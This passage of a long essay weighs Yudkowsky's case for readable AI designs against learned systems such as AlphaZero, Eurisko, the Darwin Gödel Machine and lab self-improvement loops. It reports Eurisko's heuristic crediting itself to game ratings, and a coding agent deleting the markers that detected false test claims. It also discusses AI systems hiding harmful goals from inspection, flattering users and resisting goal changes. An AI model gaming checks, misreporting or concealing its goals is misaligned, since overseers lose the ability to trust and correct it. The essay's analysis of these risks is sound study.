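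By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements, and businesses and hospitals had used it for specialised work. It could list the statements behind a conclusion, so a person could check each step. But people were still entering its knowledge, and it had not become a general learner. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models. The models could suggest new statements for Cyc, and Cyc could check the models' reasoning.

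Cyc is good evidence that built-in facts, even in enormous numbers, do not produce an ability to learn. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's plan, which relied mostly on the machinery that forms concepts. In 1998 Yudkowsky had some respect for the project, and noted that Lenat was binding his "tiny facts" together with an elegant language and many reasoning modules. By 2002 he was more critical. He recalled Lenat saying that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc was a computer, but not that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky doubted that it even knew that Cyc was a computer, because nothing in the program connected the word "computer" to any experience of one.

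Foresight Institute's *Learning and search* also objects that programmers can write only a fixed stock of concepts, with code to recognise and use each one, whereas people learn perhaps one to ten new words a day all their lives, and their old concepts keep splitting, merging and changing. Automatic search can invent new concepts, as Lenat's early program AM did, but it tends to stop finding them after a while. Someone then has to set up another search for the next concept, and entering more facts does not solve that problem.

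### Go and chess without human games

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It had first learned from the games of strong human players. Its programmers had also described each position to it in terms that Go players use, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones, or whether a "ladder" (a long chasing sequence) would capture a group.

In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, the rules and the positions of the stones, but not the games or the descriptions. It learned by playing itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

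That match doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge, because the programs also differed in other ways. A later opponent, AlphaGo Master, is a fairer test because it used the same learning method and kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made descriptions. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero network beat it 89–11. The researchers also trained a network only to imitate strong human players. It predicted their moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it within a day of starting training.

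Human beginners at Go learn about ladders almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training. A programmer would reasonably have thought the ladder a good concept to build in, but the program became stronger than any person without that help.

AlphaZero (2018) applied a more general version of the method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It won 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program whose developers had written rules for judging a position, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and by 2024 they had removed all the hand-written rules for judging positions but kept the hand-written search through possible moves.

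These results come from settings where examples are very easy to produce. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. In such settings, each question the designer settles in advance saves only 14 examples, which is worth very little, and a wrong answer can do lasting harm. The results are weaker evidence about tasks such as nursing or repairing a roof, where a machine cannot safely practise millions of times and has no fixed rules for determining at once whether it has succeeded.

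### The bitter lesson and the replies

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, generalised from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Building researchers' knowledge into a system helps for a while, he wrote, but then progress stalls and the system is overtaken by a more general method that uses much more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his view, people should build in only the methods that can find and capture complexity, chiefly search and learning, and let the system make the discoveries itself.

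The sample-size formula helps explain the pattern. A designer's knowledge saves a fixed number of examples, while computers get cheaper and the supply of data keeps growing. But Sutton's essay covers the history of a few fields, so it doesn't prove that the pattern must hold in every field.

Marcus had already disputed DeepMind's claim that its program started from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that people had written the rules of Go into the program, along with the tree search that tries out moves and replies. They had also designed the network to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the board. DeepMind weakened part of this objection with MuZero, which matched AlphaZero without using the written rules to plan. It planned with a model of each game that it had learned, though people had still written its tree search.

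The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in *A Better Lesson* (2019), his reply to Sutton. He argued that computer vision still relied on human ingenuity, but that people now used it to design networks that recognise an object anywhere in a picture, rather than to describe the objects themselves.

Marcus and Brooks are right about the architecture, and Sutton is mostly right about the concepts. Their positions conflict less than the titles suggest, since Sutton also wanted people to build search into their systems. Yudkowsky took a position between them. He wanted much more architecture than Sutton would allow, but agreed with him that a system should form its own concepts.

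Researchers disagree about which architecture to write. Marcus listed abilities he thought a machine might need from the start, including ways to represent objects, sets, places, paths and causes, and to operate on variables. The language model that turned "cat sun cat" into "A B A" learned something very like operations on variables. Training can therefore supply at least that ability, though the transformer's design probably helped.

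### Learning from a child's share of data

Children cannot play 44 million games or read the whole internet, so experiments that use about as much data as a child gets are a better test of how much a learner must start with. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two. The network learned to match what the child saw with the words people were saying. When the researchers named one of 22 familiar things and showed the network four pictures, it chose the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It had no built-in concept of a ball or a cat, but it had help that babies lack, because people had transcribed the speech, which divided it into words.

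Grammar has proved harder. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that the sentences children hear fit too many possible grammars, so children must be born with limits on which grammars they consider. This is the sample-size argument applied to language. The yearly BabyLM contest lets people test the argument by training language models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. A child has heard about 50 million by the age of five. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round, which adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

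*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results so far. The most common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model's score is the fraction of pairs in which it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would give 0.5, and individual people score about 0.9. The best model scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million.

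Models do much worse on the constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner who used the simpler rule "move the first 'is'" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on speech to children failed to follow the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence. One model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a wider set of these constructions and barely beat chance at forming questions. Training on more text, up to 100 million words, did not fix this.

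Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have not shown that a learner can do without built-in knowledge of language. They add that the models' failures do not show that such knowledge is necessary either, since a different general-purpose design might succeed. The comparison with children is also inexact, because many models have the advantage of reading their text up to ten times but the disadvantage of never seeing what the words refer to.

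The design of the network made more difference than the choice of text. ELC-BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words from the context on both sides, scored 0.80 after training on 10 million words. GPT-2, which predicts each next word from the earlier ones, scored 0.75 after training on ten times as much text. GPT-2 models did equally well on the same test whether they were trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia. According to *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding) (2026)*, design matters so much here because a model's built-in tendencies dominate what it learns when it gets only as much input as a child.

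Yudkowsky planned to teach through tasks of rising difficulty, and contestants tried something similar by giving models simple text first and harder text later. Bazin and colleagues report that the models did not consistently improve when people chose the order by hand, using measures such as sentence length, but that the order had a substantial effect when it depended on how the model was responding to the examples. People seem to be poor judges of what a network will learn easily, much as Go players would have been wrong about ladders.

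### Pretraining as a source of first concepts

Large language models start a new task with a great many concepts already learned from predicting text. The model in the "cat sun cat" test needed only two complete examples to find the rule, far fewer than the hundreds in the calculation above, because pretraining had already biased it strongly toward some rules over others. For anyone who uses the finished model, pretraining serves the purpose Yudkowsky intended for preprogrammed concepts.

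In some ways it does the job better than he expected programmers to. The network learns each concept from examples, alongside millions of related concepts, so its concepts are much less isolated than a hand-written detector. It can also combine them in ways nobody planned. People wrote the text it learned from, but they did not have to define concepts such as "butterfly".

The saving comes only after developers have trained these models on a huge amount of text, typically trillions of words. One trillion is 20,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. The text contains the human head start, because earlier generations had already sorted the world into useful categories and recorded what they found. This only partly fits Sutton's lesson. The method is general and uses enormous computation, but it depends on human knowledge far more than AlphaZero did.

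Text also lacks much of the experience behind it. Yudkowsky repeated the philosopher Stevan Harnad's comparison of a semantic network to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. A model trained only on text has a far bigger dictionary, with many examples of use, and can learn a good deal about the world from it. But Garrido and colleagues tested two models that had learned mainly from text, with video added later, and found that both were only slightly better than an untrained network at telling which of two videos was impossible. This suggests that what the models had learned about physics from text did not carry over well to video, though they date from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

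Yudkowsky's programmers would have been able to see more of what was in their system than the makers of a neural network can. They would have known which concepts they had written, and each fact they entered would have had a source and a probability that they could look up and change. When a network learns a false claim from a web page, its makers have no such entry to correct. They can train the network to give a different answer, but they cannot easily tell what else the training has changed.

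V-JEPA shows the same loss on a smaller scale. Earlier programs for intuitive physics kept a hand-coded list of objects and their positions, so a person could see which ball the program had registered as missing. V-JEPA outputs a surprise score, and researchers have to work out what caused it.

Concepts are also harder to remove from a language model than from a seed AI. Yudkowsky planned to delete a preprogrammed concept and see whether the AI could form it again. Developers can attempt something similar with a language model by removing every sentence that uses a concept from the training text and retraining the model from scratch. That is practical with 10 million words, but with trillions it would mean repeating the most expensive part of building the model for each concept tested.

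## Whether a self-improving system must understand itself

Programmers who cannot find a concept in a network's weights will struggle to improve how the network uses it. Yudkowsky expected an AI to have the same trouble improving itself, and this was one of his main reasons for wanting higher-level thought to be readable.

A seed AI becomes more intelligent by redesigning its parts. The argument for making it inspectable is that the AI must know what a part is for before it can redesign that part. Learned weights come without that information, so on this view programmers must build higher-level thought in a form that both they and the AI can read.

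An AI would not automatically know how its own mind works, just as people don't know how theirs do. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky pointed out that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus storing the memory. A network would learn no more from a file of its own weights than its makers do.

### One round of self-improvement

Suppose an AI translates well except when a sentence has one clause nested inside another. It might try to improve itself like this:

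1. It finds the weakness. This takes only a set of test sentences and a score.
2. It looks for the cause. Understanding helps most here. In a readable design, the AI could look up the part that keeps track of unfinished clauses. In a network, it could switch off groups of units and see which translations get worse, but this is slower and may give no clear answer.
3. It chooses a change. Understanding reduces the number of changes worth trying, though the AI can also guess.
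4. It makes the change. In a readable design, it can rewrite one part and leave the others alone. In a network, extra training on nested sentences alters weights throughout.
5. It checks the result. Testing is enough for whatever the tests cover, but understanding might reveal damage that they miss.
6. It starts again. The loop gains speed only if the change made the AI better at improving itself, and better translation probably would not.

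So an AI could get through the whole loop by trial and measurement. Understanding saves trials, and the saving is greatest when several changes work only in combination. Suppose the repair involves three parts, with 100 possible changes to each. If each correct change raises the score on its own, the AI needs at most 300 tests. If the score rises only when all three are correct, it may need

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tests

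If each test takes a minute, 300 tests take five hours and a million take almost two years. A designer who understands the parts can plan all three changes together.

### Eurisko's rules for changing rules

Eurisko, which Yudkowsky considered the closest thing to a seed AI, grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM. As Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg explain in a short history on the Alignment Forum, Lenat gave AM hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics. AM used them to modify small pieces of Lisp code in search of interesting mathematical concepts. For example, it could turn multiplication into squaring by using the same number twice. Starting from set theory, it got as far as prime numbers. But it could not invent good heuristics for the new subjects it reached, and it stopped making discoveries.

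The obvious solution was to let the program modify its heuristics too. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, explains why this was harder than he had expected. A small change to the Lisp code for a mathematical concept often produced another sensible concept, but a small change to the code for a heuristic nearly always produced rubbish. Lenat therefore devised a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Small changes to the slots usually made sense, so Eurisko's heuristics could modify one another, for instance by narrowing a rule that was seldom useful.

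Eurisko is good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's argument. It still relied heavily on trial and error, but more of its trials succeeded because it changed meaningful parts.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, where players design fleets of warships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how the program simulated battles, analysed the results, adjusted its fleets and fought again. It found, for example, that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand energy guns. Lenat won the national tournament two years running, although the organisers changed the rules in between. He also used Eurisko to design computer chips.

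It is hard to know how much credit the program deserves for this. Lenat attributed 60 per cent of the Traveller victory to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, and he had a reason to be generous to his software. He never published the code, and nobody reproduced his results. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on LessWrong, proposes testing whether ordinary methods could have won the tournament. The test would be useful because almost any kind of automatic search suits a game with fixed rules and battles that are quick to simulate. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that people have since found the code for both programs in public archives, so researchers can now examine Eurisko directly.

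Eurisko also produced a heuristic that exploited the rating system. It quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat could not at first see why. He found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to watch it closely to work this out, but he could at least read the rule.

Yudkowsky valued Eurisko's method more than its victories. He thought self-modifying heuristics were probably at least as general as neural networks or simulated evolution. He guessed that other researchers had not reused them because the code was unavailable and the design was too complicated to rebuild quickly. He later wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But in 2008 he said it had stopped improving because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most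 of a search. If he was right, a program can read and rewrite its own rules without understanding them well enough to keep improving.

### The Gödel machine's proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, went to the other extreme and replaced trial and error with proof. His *Gödel Machines*, first released in 2003, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

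The machine starts with axioms, which are formal statements that it takes as given. They describe its hardware, its entire code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility, a number that measures how well it achieves its goal. A part called the proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs until it finds one showing, for some particular rewrite, that

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

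Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. It finds a rewrite that takes an hour to install and doubles its earnings, but deletes the proof searcher, so that no later rewrite is possible. Rewriting now would earn 999 × 2 = 1,998 points, nearly twice what it would get by never changing. But suppose the axioms also imply that another 100 hours of searching will turn up a rewrite that triples its earnings. Waiting would then bring in

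100 + (899 × 3) = 2,797 points

The machine therefore cannot prove that it should rewrite itself now, and it keeps searching. Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal because the machine will not rewrite itself for a small gain when it can prove that waiting would bring a larger one.

As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. A new testing tool might help one program that writes code and hinder another, depending on how the model inside each was trained. Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if a Gödel machine has no provably useful rewrite, people will not find one either. But this applies only to provable improvements. Engineers routinely adopt changes on good evidence, including many that a Gödel machine would have to reject for lack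 of proof.

A machine could have axioms about all its own code and still lack the understanding a seed AI would need, which is a short account of what each part is for. Such axioms would be easy to write for a neural network, because they would only have to list the weights and define the arithmetic. They would describe the network completely, but a proof that changing one weight improves the translation of nested clauses could be hopelessly long.

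### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a self-rewriting program but replaced its proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The model's weights stay fixed. Ordinary Python code around the model supplies its instructions and tools and organises its work. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

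The system keeps an archive of agents and chooses one to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent analyses the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scores poorly, because it may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later. This gives the system a way to find changes that only work together.

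The researchers ran 80 rounds of this on each of two tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and a step in which the agent reviews proposed solutions.

Two comparisons help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agents could not improve the process of modifying them. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest agent. Both versions did worse than the full system. The first comparison matters more for seed AI because it suggests that earlier improvements made later ones easier to find.

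The experiment assumes that an agent with a better coding score will also be better at modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by all its descendants. This measure is closer to what a self-improving system needs, since an agent may perform its task well and still produce poor descendants.

Yudkowsky had said that an AI without an understanding of its own architecture could do little more than speed up its existing procedures. The Darwin Gödel Machine went further and wrote itself new procedures. But it rewrote only its Python code, which both people and language models can read, and left the model's weights unchanged. The framework would in principle let an agent rewrite its own training program and train a new model, but the researchers left that for later because of the cost. They also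 did not let the system change the procedure for choosing agents.

So the machine supports Yudkowsky's view that a readable design helps with self-improvement, but it counts against his view that programmers would have to understand thought before they could build a mind that understood programs. Here the ability to read the design came from a trained network, and nobody had to know how the network did it.

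Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to stop agents from claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. Like Eurisko, it found a way to cheat. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect false claims. The researchers could see this in the agent's code, but if training had produced a similar trick inside the model's weights, it would not have appeared in any line of code.

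### AI research by AI

A laboratory is a much larger loop, and it can also train new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. Engineers were each adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, disagreed.

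Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI and asks them to make the program run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The model can do this by repeatedly rewriting and timing the program, without knowing what any weight in the small AI will do. Yudkowsky thought this kind of self-improvement was possible without understanding, but he may have underestimated how much it could achieve.

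Claude has also done work that comes closer to research. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The agents designed and ran their own experiments for a total of 800 hours, and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

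Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and had models propose their own. A second model, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people did badly, so this doesn't mean that the model usually has better judgement than researchers.

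A laboratory can also improve the data and the training method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with published methods and texts from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better texts made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A laboratory can choose between two collections of text by training a model on each and comparing the models' scores, without knowing what either model has learned.

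Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still thought that computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if progress depends on testing many ideas.

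### How much faster the loop has become

Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but around 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. It also reports that, in an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

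These two accounts may not conflict. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a looser idea than a program that redesigns itself. AI could do much of that work while people's decisions and the time experiments take still limited the pace. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks after the report, and Google had released more models in between. But the report was designed to measure acceleration, so it is the better evidence on that point.

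The picture at Anthropic is less clear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's research had sped up and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that faster researchers also need more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli used a model in which

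rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

In a late-2026 comment on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training by trial and error on reasoning problems. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was making the same advance later. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence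 that METR had found most informative.

### What the loops leave unread

A laboratory can follow its progress closely without knowing what has improved inside the model. OpenAI has published a measure of how badly its models predict text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from early 2026, seven times as fast. The measure is useful for comparing training methods, but researchers cannot tell from it which internal parts have changed or what they now do.

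A laboratory can improve a model by changing the data or the training program and training again, without repairing the old network part by part. The argument for visibility assumes that an AI must redesign the parts that do its thinking, but a laboratory redesigns the process that produces them. That process consists mostly of readable code and data, so the people and AI systems working on it have the descriptions they need, even though the resulting network has none.

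This weakens the argument itself as well as its urgency. AI systems have improved their tools and helped train better successors even though their weights are unreadable, so self-improvement does not generally require readable higher-level thought.

Yudkowsky's argument is still a good one when a repair must leave everything else unchanged, which retraining a network cannot guarantee. In a readable design, someone could edit the faulty part and check what depended on it. AERA, a later system built from readable parts, was meant to allow this kind of change. A seed AI would need a similar kind of edit to change its methods while keeping its goals.

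Trial and error also becomes less attractive as each trial gets more expensive. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶. A laboratory can afford many experiments of that size, but they save money only if their results hold for large models. The agents' method for supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly. When small experiments are misleading, a laboratory has to pay for larger ones or find out why the method works.

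People still choose most of the problems in these self-improvement loops and decide which results to trust, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement. Yudkowsky could reply that the loops will eventually stall for lack of insight, as he thought Eurisko had. The evidence as of December 2026 doesn't rule that out, but it also doesn't show that the missing insight would have to include understanding the weights.

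In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits for measures such as prediction error, and not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on prediction error, one being that it leaves out the later training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. There would be much less need for such an agreement if Yudkowsky had been right that a system could do little more than speed itself up without understanding its own architecture.

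## What a safe design needs to show, and what can be read from a trained network

A laboratory can retrain a model and compare test scores to improve it, even if nobody can interpret its internals. Scores are less useful for judging whether a powerful AI is safe, because an AI with harmful goals might behave well in tests until it had the power to pursue those goals. Its developers could judge its safety much better if they could inspect its goals directly.

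### An assumption for designers to avoid

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised programmers not to make a seed AI's safety depend on watching it think, though he wanted them to be able to see inside it.

His reasoning starts with a toll bridge. People who forecast its income cautiously assume that half the expected number of drivers will use it. The engineers, to be equally cautious, assume ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought the designers of a benevolent AI should plan like the engineers and assume whatever makes their job harder. He sorted assumptions on this principle, and four of his pairs are relevant here:

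| Easier assumption, which a careful designer avoids | Harder assumption, which a careful designer plans for |
|---|---|
| People can observe the AI's thinking and know for certain that it is Friendly | The AI's thinking is opaque, and it would probably manage to hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried |
| Training has lasting effects, and the AI lacks the skill to rewrite its goals fully | The AI understands its own goals and can change them in any way |
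| The hardware and software are reliable | The hardware makes errors or the software has bugs |
| The programmers have completely understood the problem | The programmers make fundamental philosophical errors |

Under the easier assumption in the second row, he listed neural networks that are opaque to themselves. An AI that cannot read its own goals cannot easily rewrite them or resist changes to them, so its programmers can alter it without first giving it a reason. By this reasoning, opacity has a safety benefit as well as a danger.

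A short calculation shows why hidden thoughts matter so much. Suppose designers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI has harmful goals. Their inspection finds such goals 95 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of harmful goals falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.006

But suppose an AI with harmful goals can conceal them so well that the inspection finds them only 5 per cent of the time. The chance after a clean result is then

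(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.095

The designers have learned almost nothing, and they may not know which of the two calculations applies.

Yudkowsky relied on the design of the goals instead. He thought programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, so he wanted an AI whose goals included learning what "Friendly" meant and helping to correct those mistakes. The programmers would have to understand these goals when they built the AI, even if they could not follow its thoughts once it was running. That understanding is probably harder to achieve than the ability to monitor a mind.

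He still saw some use in monitoring. He acknowledged that designers can make their assumptions so cautious that the problem becomes impossible, and he favoured extra safety margins wherever they took little effort to add. On this view, being able to see what the AI is thinking is a useful margin, but a design that depends on this for safety is not safe enough.

### Tanks, clouds and smiles

In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky used a well-known story to warn against trusting a network because it passes its tests. The US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on photographs of trees with and without tanks, and it did well on other photographs they had held back. When the army tried the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned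 to recognise the weather.

Yudkowsky noted that the story might be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report, but that people who build networks do have to worry about this kind of failure. The story is therefore not evidence of how often such failures happen, but its logic is sound. If every tank in the test photographs is under a cloudy sky, correct answers cannot show whether the network has learned to recognize tanks or clouds. Someone who could read the network might have noticed that it was measuring brightness.

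Yudkowsky used the story to criticise a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested that machines first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that more powerful machines then take that happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that the recogniser might learn something that was only correlated with happiness in the training examples. A superintelligence that pursued it might fill space with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

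Hibbard read a draft and replied that the comparison with the tank network did not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in general. By then he had replaced his first proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement train the happiness recogniser, and the happiness it recognises trains the machine's actions.

Hibbard had a point, because the tank network had finished learning before the army used it. A machine that kept learning could mistake a painted smile for happiness, then adjust when people disagreed. But this works only if people notice the mistake while they can still correct it. The machine might also learn to get people to agree by deceiving them, much as language models have learned to flatter their users.

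In a later chapter on the ethics of AI, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more everyday reason for preferring methods that people can inspect. They imagined a bank that uses a learning program to judge mortgage applications. The program has no data on applicants' race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. The bank may find it almost impossible to discover why if the program is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, which works through a series of explicit questions, an auditor might find that it is using addresses in poor districts.

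A decision tree learns its rules from data, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky's preference for readable methods does not require people to write every judgement by hand. A bank can follow that preference by using a decision tree for mortgages, but it is much harder to follow for holding a conversation or translating a novel, because nobody has made a decision tree that can do either.

### From a design requirement to a warning

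By 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accepted that people could "grow" a powerful AI without understanding it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on their book's website, contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue with large language models. People wrote Deep Blue's code by hand, so they can look at any piece of it and see what it does and how it relates to the rest. A large language model may not have a description that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind one kind of behaviour might occur in a thousand different places.

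They still think people could come to understand intelligence the way they understand fire. People know what fire is and can control it, even though nobody can say which fragment of a burning log will become the first ember to float away. They say scientists might even understand ChatGPT one day, but think scaling up something like it to superintelligence before then would be an extremely bad idea.

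Yudkowsky had come to fear the kind of network he had once expected to fail. In 2001 he had already told designers to plan for opaque thinking, which deliberately designed goals were supposed to make tolerable. The new problem was that a trained network was opaque and also lacked those designed goals.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk Magazine, thought its conclusions had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. Collier also argued that growing an AI might count against the book's argument, because the most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, and this text contains human values and ways of thinking. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his argument never depended on one kind of architecture. They say that an AI able to do everything people want from it would be very hard to make safe even if engineers understood every part, and that growing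 it makes this harder.

Collier's argument weakens one older worry, which was how a designer in 2001 could give an AI the vast amount of knowledge that people use in moral judgements. A language model picks up much of this knowledge from its training text. But it could know what people value without acting on it, and the same text contains plenty of lies and manipulation. To find out which of these values and behaviours the model has adopted, someone would need to look at how it makes decisions.

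Dean Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, also describes networks as grown but does not regard their opacity as a flaw. Ball compares them to markets, which work without a central designer and which nobody can fully explain. Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, without ever explaining them perfectly. Following the scientist Stephen Wolfram, Ball suggests that networks may be powerful partly because training is not limited to processes that have a simple explanation. This is a conjecture, and at least one trained process does have a short explanation, the use of circles by the small network that learned to add.

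### How a sparse dictionary splits up activity

Interpretability researchers try to add the labels that training leaves out. For several years, most of them thought a single neuron, their name for a hidden unit, was the wrong thing to label. One neuron in an image network, for example, seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons.

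*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A layer of 512 neurons would have 512 labels if each neuron stood for one concept, but the number of pairs is

512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816

A sparse dictionary is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. It rewrites the activity of a layer as the sum of a few "features" from a long list. Training one involves these steps:

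1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text. For each word or word fragment, they record the activity of the layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. The dictionary calculates how active each feature is. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses the formula fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ). Here eᵢ is the pattern to which feature i responds, and cᵢ sets how strong the match has to be. If the result would be negative, the feature is off.
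3. The dictionary adds up the active features to rebuild the original activity: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … Each dᵢ is the pattern that feature i contributes, and b is a fixed starting point.
4. A score measures how well this worked: loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the patterns to reduce the loss. The researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

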